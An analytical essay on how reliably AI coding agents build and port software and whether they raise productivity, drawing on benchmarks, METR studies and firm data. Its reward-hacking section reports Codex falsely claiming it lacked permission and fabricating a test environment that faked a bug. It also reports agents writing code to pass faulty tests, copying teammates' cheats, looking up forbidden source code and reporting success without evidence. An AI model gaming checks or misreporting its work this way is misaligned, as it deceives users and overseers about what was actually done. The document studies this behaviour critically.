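A smaller port earlier in the year had a better way to check the new code. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andreas Kling, who leads the development of the new web browser Ladybird, on moving parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. These parts turn a JavaScript program into a tree that shows its structure, and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the engine to run. Kling required the old and new versions to produce the same output, byte for byte.

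Any JavaScript file can therefore serve as a test. Someone can give it to both versions and compare the results without writing down the right answer first. The method would be harder to use for all of Bun, because much of what Bun does depends on timing, networks and other programs.

Kling produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and found no regressions. He also supervised the agents much more closely than Sumner did, choosing what to port and in what order, and steering them with hundreds of small prompts. It is tempting to credit this for the clean result. But Bun had 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust, and at that rate 25,000 lines would have about

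19 × 25,000 / 780,000 ≈ 0.6.

So a port of this size might well have had none even with looser supervision.

Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js was missing a middleware test. It differs from Bun mainly in that Sumner's agents had to pass the entire old test suite. According to the security report quoted in *Let's talk about LLMs*, Cloudflare's choice of tests by feature is a sensible way to move quickly, but it can leave out the "ugly regression tests" that a mature program collects over the years. Developers often write these tests after unexpected failures, so a team that picks tests by feature is likely to miss them, and a reviewing agent that sees only the new code has no reason to look for them.

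Anthropic's C compiler, from early 2026, is closer to a program written from scratch. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write it in Rust without copying an existing compiler's code. They produced about 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and the compiler could build Linux. But C has large published test suites and a compiler, GCC, that programmers have trusted for decades. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of its files and the new compiler only the rest. If the resulting system failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could find it by changing which files those were.

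*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) classes this compiler and a web browser that agents wrote as re-implementations, for which tests and working examples already exist. Lockwood noticed that by late July neither project had changed for months. They are therefore better evidence of what agents can build than of what people go on to use.

### Two jobs of an oracle

An old program lets agents check whether their code is right, and it also contains decisions about what "right" means. Suppose a library has an old lending program whose code nobody can find. An agent could still use the program to lend an imaginary book on 31 January, look at the due date and copy the rule, so nobody at the library would have to remember the rule or write it down.

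Gergely lists three conditions for repeating what Bun did: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the attempt will work. Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Gergely quotes, thinks Fable works best on hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions". A port is that sort of task because the earlier developers have already made most of the decisions, which helps explain why the ports went so well.

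Some benchmarks remove part of this help. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) required agents to rebuild 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. For each program, the agents had the manual and a working copy that they could run but not inspect, and they had no internet access. Yang and colleagues compare running the original to asking a product manager what a command should do. They scored the new programs with tests that the agents never saw.

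None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. A full rebuild had to pass every test, which is a strict standard because the median program had 770 of them. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test independently would pass all 770 only about 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰). But strictness doesn't fully explain the result, since even the best model rarely passed 95% of the tests.

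Each agent had at most six hours per program, and Opus 4.7 used $3.81 of computing on average. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues gave four models access to the internet and told them not to cheat. Automated judges decided that three of the four had cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original code, though the judges often disagreed.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark by the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, set a similar task with 25 programs and much larger budgets. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7, which fully solved no tasks in the other benchmark, had the highest score, 56%. The 19-day run cost $2,600.

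Clark (2026), in the newsletter Import AI, reports that another took 14 hours and $251, for work that Epoch AI and METR thought would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The programs in the two benchmarks differ, so money can't explain the whole gap between 0% and 56%. Still, a $4 attempt doesn't show that agents cannot do the job. Every model failed on MirrorCode's most complex programs, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates would take an engineer weeks to months without AI. Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models.

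### Starting from a description

In both benchmarks, agents could run the original program. Egashira and colleagues instead wrote detailed descriptions of 165 of the same 200 programs. Agents had to write each program from its description, without access to the original or its tests. In a separate task, agents had to write a test suite from the same description.

To measure how good those test suites were, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty copies of each original program, each breaking one requirement. In one copy, a command that was supposed to accept several files ignored the second. A test that tried only one file would miss this. The last column shows how many faulty copies the agents' tests caught.

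| Model | Original tests that its programs passed | Faulty copies that its tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 19.3% |

The results in the first column are impressive because the best agents wrote whole programs from a description and got most of the behaviour right without anything to compare them with. The results in the second column are worse, since the best agent's tests would miss about nine out of 20 faults of the kind the researchers planted. Letting the agents run the original while they wrote the tests made no difference, which suggests they understood what the program should do but didn't think of enough ways it could go wrong.

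Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify, and that fully autonomous development of new software is out of reach until they can verify it. But the comparison is a little unfair to the agents' tests, because the researchers designed each faulty copy to fail a particular test in the original suite. That suite therefore catches every faulty copy, while any other suite, even one by a good human tester, would probably miss some. The study didn't measure how well human testers do on the same task, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than the agents.

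The descriptions were also much better than those most software projects start with. Their median length was over 5,600 words. The researchers had an agent draft each one from the original tests, then kept correcting it until the description caused fewer than 5% of the failures in the agents' tests. In effect, this removed the oracle's first function but kept the second, because the text now contained the answers that the old program would have given.

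Other benchmarks give agents less help. *ProjDevBench* (2026) gives them a written description of a project and classes tasks as hard if they start with no code. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build other agents from a user's plain-language request, and none came close to delivering what the user requested. Wang and colleagues found that the coding agents often fitted their work to the examples they could see, wrote code that looked complete but did little when it ran, or reported success without evidence. Bun's agents had also written functions that did nothing, but that project had reviewing agents and a test suite that could expose them.

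### A result that would settle the question

Another port, even one ten times the size of Bun, would not settle whether agents can build large systems without an oracle, because a port already has one. One celebrated new program would not settle it either, because people rarely publish their failed attempts, so nobody could tell how many there had been.

A convincing experiment would start with perhaps 20 organisations that each need a large program unlike any they have now. The researchers would choose the organisations before any work began and publish every result. For each organisation, one group of agents would build the program with no help except the chance to question its future users. A second group would also get a test suite that outside engineers had written after their own interviews. A human team would build a third version, with access to the users but no ready-made tests.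 After a year of real use, the researchers would count the serious faults in each version and ask the users which one they would keep.

If the first group's programs did about as well as the human team's, agents could evidently work out what was wanted and check their own work. If only the second group's did that well, agents would still depend on other people to decide what counts as correct. If both groups' programs did much worse than the human team's, even a good test suite would not be enough, and the ports would have succeeded more because of the old programs than because of the tests.

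## How reliably agents do software tasks

Most requests to coding agents, such as fixing a bug or adding an option, are much smaller than a port of Bun. Two figures from November 2026 give very different impressions of how reliably agents complete tasks. The research organisation METR found that the best models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI found that its own agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both figures can be correct because they cover different tasks and count success differently.

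### Real bugs and hidden tests

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. The best models scored roughly 95% on it by mid-2026. Each task gives the agent a real bug report about a public Python project, such as the website framework Django, and the code as it stood before the repair. The agent passes only if its version of the code passes every test, including some it hasn't seen.

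Most of the tasks are short. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report estimates that a human engineer would need under 15 minutes for 38.8% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for 52.2%, one to four hours for 8.4%, and more than four hours for 0.6% (three tasks). An agent could therefore score 91% without fixing any bug that would take a person more than an hour.

The answers are also public. The projects published their fixes long ago, so a model may have seen them in training and may pass partly from memory. Tessl, whose specification tool Böckeler tried, reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because of leaked answers and narrow tests. It quotes Bing Liu of Scale AI, who agrees and adds that some of the tasks are ambiguous. Liu helped create SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark designed to resist leaks, so he isn't neutral, but OpenAI had little to gain from dropping a test its models did well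 on.

Leaks and missing tests make the score too high, while tests that require a detail missing from the bug report make it too low. For example, if a hidden test requires the exact error message "Invalid loan date", an agent that writes "Loan date is not valid" fails even though its program works. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also had to drop eight tasks because even the official repair failed in the test set-up.

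A repair can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. If the same proportion held for a model that passes 95% of the tasks, maintainers would accept about 48% of its repairs. The rejected repairs weren't necessarily wrong, because a function can give the right due dates and still be written in a way that nobody wants to maintain. Models have improved since the report appeared in April.

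The harness also affects the score. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant overall improvement across 35 releases of Qwen Code with the same model, but results rose and fell from one release to the next. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, with a correlation of 0.44, and to use more tokens. Changes to the code that manages the context or communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. Every decline that the researchers traced in detail had passed the project's automated checks, which tested the harness as a program but didn't measure how well the agent repaired bugs.

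Some of that movement was probably chance. The study used 50 tasks, so one task is worth two percentage points, and each release attempted each task only twice. The model was also fairly small and had ten minutes per task. Still, the movement means that a published score measures a model and a harness together, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues recommend that researchers report the harness version too.

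### Which pull requests people merge

Merge rates measure what the tests leave out, namely whether somebody was willing to take the change. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed pull requests by five agents in 489 public Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. People merged 77% of them. The rates for the individual agents differ enormously:

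| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

Codex accounts for almost two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex's rate. The combined rate for the other four agents is 55%.

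The table is not a reliable ranking of the agents, because they worked on different tasks in different projects. Codex also let users look at its changes before opening a pull request, so many of its failures may never have been submitted, whereas Copilot's agent opened a draft pull request as soon as it began work. In some projects, the person who merged a change was probably the one who had asked for it.

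People mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that narrow, clearly defined changes generally had higher and steadier merge rates than changes that required a wide understanding of the project. The rates stayed fairly stable between the first agent-written pull request in a project and the latest. All of this data is from before the winter of 2025–26, when agents improved sharply, so the percentages probably understate what current agents could get merged on the same tasks. However, people also give current agents harder tasks.

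### How long a task agents can finish

SWE-bench can no longer separate the best models, and merge rates depend on what people choose to delegate. METR measures tasks by the time a person needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve, which amounts to

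chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2 whatever b is.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR hires are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the program might need much less time.

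The horizons have grown very fast. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

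On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. In March, Cotra, who now works for METR, had already called her own forecast much too conservative.

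Outsiders have checked METR's method, and the trend holds up better than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

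A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

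### Why OpenAI's figures are lower

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, covers the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
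|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between these figures and a time horizon. If three hours and six hours are typical of the two bands, the odds of success in October were 0.85 (46 to 54) at three hours and 0.54 (35 to 65) at six, so doubling the task length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Extending the curve to shorter tasks puts 50% success at about 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% at only about 17 minutes. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, but even a large error would leave the result far below a working week.

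The writer Ramez Naam thinks this discredits the famous chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam had to infer the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the ratios are uncertain, but this uncertainty is much too small to explain the whole gap.

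Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program scores it. A researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a request that is vague, depends on last week's conversation, or turns out to be impossible. The human times also differ, since OpenAI estimates how much effort the job would take its own staff, who know the code.

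The two organisations also count success differently. OpenAI's figures are for work completed without human help, so an agent can fail because it needed one correction. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved human intervention, and the charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. So someone who stays available to help will see many more tasks completed than the reported 35%.

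OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't by itself show how much the agents improved. People probably give better agents harder work, in which case the agents improved more than the table shows.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Agents probably do worse on serving code because of factors such as its demands on speed or the number of other systems it has to work with, rather than because its results are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that AI progress has sped up most in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to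 check and developers can therefore train on them. But tests can check serving code at least as easily as they can check whether someone has spotted a problem in a training run.

The difficulty of checking results does seem to explain why agents do poorly on more open-ended work. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including some outside programming, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

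### One error in a hundred steps

An agent that edits, tests and corrects a program may take hundreds of steps. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Now suppose that checks along the way catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs each one they catch. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an error behind, and the chance becomes

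0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

With the checks, the agent can take about 1,000 steps before its chance of success falls back to 37%. So better checks can help an agent complete longer tasks as much as a better model can.

Catching nine errors in ten is ambitious, though. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the best agent's own tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults. At that rate, 0.445% of steps leave an error behind, and a 100-step task succeeds about 64% of the time. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, finds that models write poor tests when simply asked for them. He gets better results with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Even then, the models leave obvious gaps unless a person tells them how to vary the inputs.

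Luu used to work for Centaur, a small processor company where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Centaur did no code review by default, and Luu says it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But its tests were the work of people who did little else, so its record doesn't show what an agent could achieve with its own tests.

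The arithmetic also assumes that errors occur independently, but in METR's data they don't. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at around a third in all six attempts and failed at another third in all six. If every attempt had been a fair coin toss, each of those shares would have been one in 64.

Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With a 50% chance on each independent attempt, an agent that can recognise a correct answer would succeed within six tries 98% of the time. GPT-5 reached a limit of about two-thirds of the tasks, no matter how often it tried. OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. If errors occurred at a steady rate, an agent with a 50% chance on a task of 2 hours 20 minutes would have a 79% chance on one a third as long. The rough curve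 above doesn't reach 80% until tasks are an eighth as long. Agents evidently fail some short tasks for reasons other than length, perhaps because the request lacks something they need.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking distorts all of these measurements because it looks like success. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores. People who use agents at work seldom check the results that carefully.

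In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the real program in a normal browser. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and produced a video of its own test instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but the bug didn't behave that way when Luu tried the two versions by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake version of the bug.

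In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how often such behaviour occurs and what encourages it, in 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong. For the library, a test might require that a book lent on 5 March be due on 6 April. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted agents that did so as cheating.

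When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or sixteen with a shared file that recorded each teammate's submissions and whether they were accepted. In the first round, 33% of team agents (133 of 408) cheated, although the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 44% (30 of 68) cheated.

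Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. Marking the teammate's cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent that reviews another agent's work is therefore a less independent check than it appears, at least if it can see how other agents got their code accepted.

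A fake browser built to satisfy a sceptical user makes more sense as a way of reaching a goal than as "autocomplete". It got the agent past the request for evidence without finding the bug. "Autocomplete" would hardly have led anyone to expect it because it isn't typical code, and neither is a special line in `due_date` for the one date that a test tries.

Defenders of the autocomplete view reasonably reply that training on test scores rewards such shortcuts, so the behaviour doesn't require any goal inside the model. A shortcut is often easier to write than a proper fix, so the model may happen to produce it more often during training, in which case training reinforces it more.

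This reply is probably right about where reward hacking comes from, and it successfully defends the claim that the model only predicts tokens. But "autocomplete" is still a poor guide to what agents will do. It leads people to ask what code usually looks like, so they expect common bugs and miss a special line written to pass a particular check. They would look for that line if they asked what would pass the check.

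Vaid's results support each view to some extent. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating when there was no example to imitate, which fits an agent whose training has made it sensitive to what earns a pass, although some agents may have interpreted the sentence as permission. The spread of rejected cheats fits the autocomplete view better, because a model that continues the pattern in front of it will copy a method even if it was rejected, while an agent optimizing only for passing should avoid a method that has just failed. A team whose agents see each other's work should probably remove rejected cheats from the record as well as accepted ones.

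## Whether they make programmers and firms more productive

Even an agent that never made a mistake would speed up only the work it does. Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made this argument about programming tools in general in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He divided the difficulty of software into an essential part, deciding what a program must be, and an accidental part, expressing it in code. Tools mostly help with the accidental part, so he predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

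Suppose coding takes a fraction f of all the work and a tool makes it free. The rest still takes 1 − f of the old time, so output can rise to at most

1 / (1 − f)

times its old level. In an earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks suggested allowing a third of a project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. With f = 1/6, free coding multiplies output by only 1.2. A tenfold gain would need f = 9/10. The consulting firm Bain, which *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* cites, puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the work, which gives a limit of about 1.3 to 1.5.

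The obvious reply is that f isn't fixed, because agents also test, debug and plan. If an agent did all the coding and testing in Brooks's schedule, f would be 2/3 and the limit would be 3. If it did the planning too, there would be no limit. But agents also create work, since somebody has to write the request and check what comes back. If that takes a sixth of the original effort, the limit falls from 3 to

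1 / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2.

Brooks's arithmetic is therefore sound but can't predict much until someone measures how much work agents remove and how much they add. Anthropic's experience suggests that both amounts are large. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk in which Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said that writing code, writing tests and restructuring old code rarely slow her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

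### Timing individual programmers

The first experiments with coding assistants found large gains. In one, by Peng and colleagues, programmers with an assistant wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. The task was easy for the assistant, because the published code that models train on probably contains many similar servers. Field studies found that people with assistants produced 14% to 51% more, and trials of code completion by Cui and colleagues found a gain of roughly 26%. Those studies counted output such as lines of code, pull requests and commits (saved sets of changes). A programmer can raise all three counts without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several.

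METR's trial in early 2025 avoided this problem (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large public projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers first listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any corrections that reviewers asked for.

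The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the expectations and the result were:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| The developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them. They cautioned that the result might not hold for other programmers or later models. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI tools, but its finding about programmers' beliefs is less dated. People who had just spent weeks working both with and without AI still misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points,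 so surveys that ask programmers how much time they save are weak evidence.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so both include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes reports that nevertheless presented the first figure as an 18% productivity boost.

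The selection of developers and tasks is a bigger problem than the intervals. Some developers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

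Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the long task from a trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its trial's estimates, but can't tell by how much. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial is weak evidence that AI had begun to save experienced developers time by late 2025, and hardly any evidence of how much time it saved. It also ended before most of 2026's improvements in agents.

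### What 718 firms got for more code

Employers care about how much finished work they get for their payroll, which trials of single tasks don't measure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Its August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records link the code people wrote to the tasks it was for, and show when each firm adopted Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

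Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted the tools at different times. As an invented example, suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 by June. A similar firm that won't adopt them until autumn goes from 100 to 107 over the same months. The first firm would probably have had the same rise of 7 without agents, so their estimated effect is 30 − 7 = 23 pull requests a week.

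This comparison works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at similar rates. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the date of adoption depends a good deal on how long security and legal approval takes. The comparison would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just as they began a big new project.

They estimated the effects of agents separately from those of earlier assistants, meaning completion and chat:

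| | Completion and chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | No significant change | No significant change |

All three rises were statistically significant for agents, but only the rise in commits was significant for completion and chat. These are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

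Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program in which teams record their tasks as "issues". An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. Agents seemed to raise the number of resolved issues slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. An increase in the size of issues could have hidden a gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

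A firm can also use a productivity gain to employ fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If a firm finished 12% more work with 13.8% fewer engineers, the limits of the two ranges, each engineer would finish about 1.3 times as much work (1.12 / 0.862 ≈ 1.3). That combination is unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out a gain of more than 12% in output per engineer.

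The firms' extra code was mostly delayed in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. It also reports that the share of pull requests where a reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%.

Pull requests didn't get bigger, which suggests that reviewers found more problems in each one. Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the firm began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after some of it caused outages. On that engineer's project, only one person could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

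Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, and the result for finished work changed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new estimates for agents:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline significant |
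| Review time | +49% | +56% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. The samples differ, but firms also had time to use better agents in the extra five months. It now appears that firms get a modest but measurable gain from agents, well under half the rise in pull requests.

### How a review queue limits output

A modest rise in pull requests can cause a long delay. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 reviews a week and 15 arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives irregularly and some reviews take longer than others, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

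1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (20 − 15) = 0.2 weeks,

or one working day. If arrivals rise by 23%, to 18.45, the average becomes 1 / 1.55 ≈ 0.65 weeks, more than three working days. The reviewers are no slower than before.

Rejected pull requests make this worse because they need another review. If reviewers reject 13% of the pull requests they review, including resubmitted ones, each needs 1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15 reviews on average. If they reject 25%, each needs 1.33. Combined with the 23% rise in pull requests, that means about 43% more reviews, or 21 a week. The team can handle only 20, so its queue grows until someone changes how they work. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that AI makes the typical task quicker but leaves a few that take far longer than usual, because the code looks plausible but is wrong, and these delay all the tasks behind them.

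Delays at the firms grew much less than in this example. Many teams presumably had more time to spare, and firms also moved people into reviewing. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. Firms can't keep moving people into review indefinitely, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and new employees need time to learn it.

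In 2026, GitHub fell behind in checking reports of security holes in public software, which it does before adding them to its reviewed database. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that the median wait for this check rose from 0.4 days for reports published in January to 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. The wait grew even though GitHub completed 1,560 reviews in May, more than five times its usual monthly number. GitHub blames a sharp rise in incoming reports. The study can't establish how much of that rise came from AI, and the delays were in checking reports, not code.

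Programmers' own accounts agree with the data from firms. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. O'Reilly points to data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Across 28 million runs, activity on unfinished work was very high, but the main versions of programs changed only as often as before or less often.

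Review may be less of a bottleneck in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people on GitHub reviewed agents' pull requests less often than those by humans and merged them several times faster. But other, equally reasonable analyses of the same data reversed these trends. The evidence for a review bottleneck is therefore strongest for companies that pay to track their engineers, which probably review code more carefully than most.

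### From lines of code to releases

The largest study of individual developers also found that gains shrink between writing code and finishing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used Microsoft's usage records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Because so many developers now use AI privately that current non-users make a poor comparison group, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

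Developers who had adopted completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced, relative to what they would have done otherwise:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

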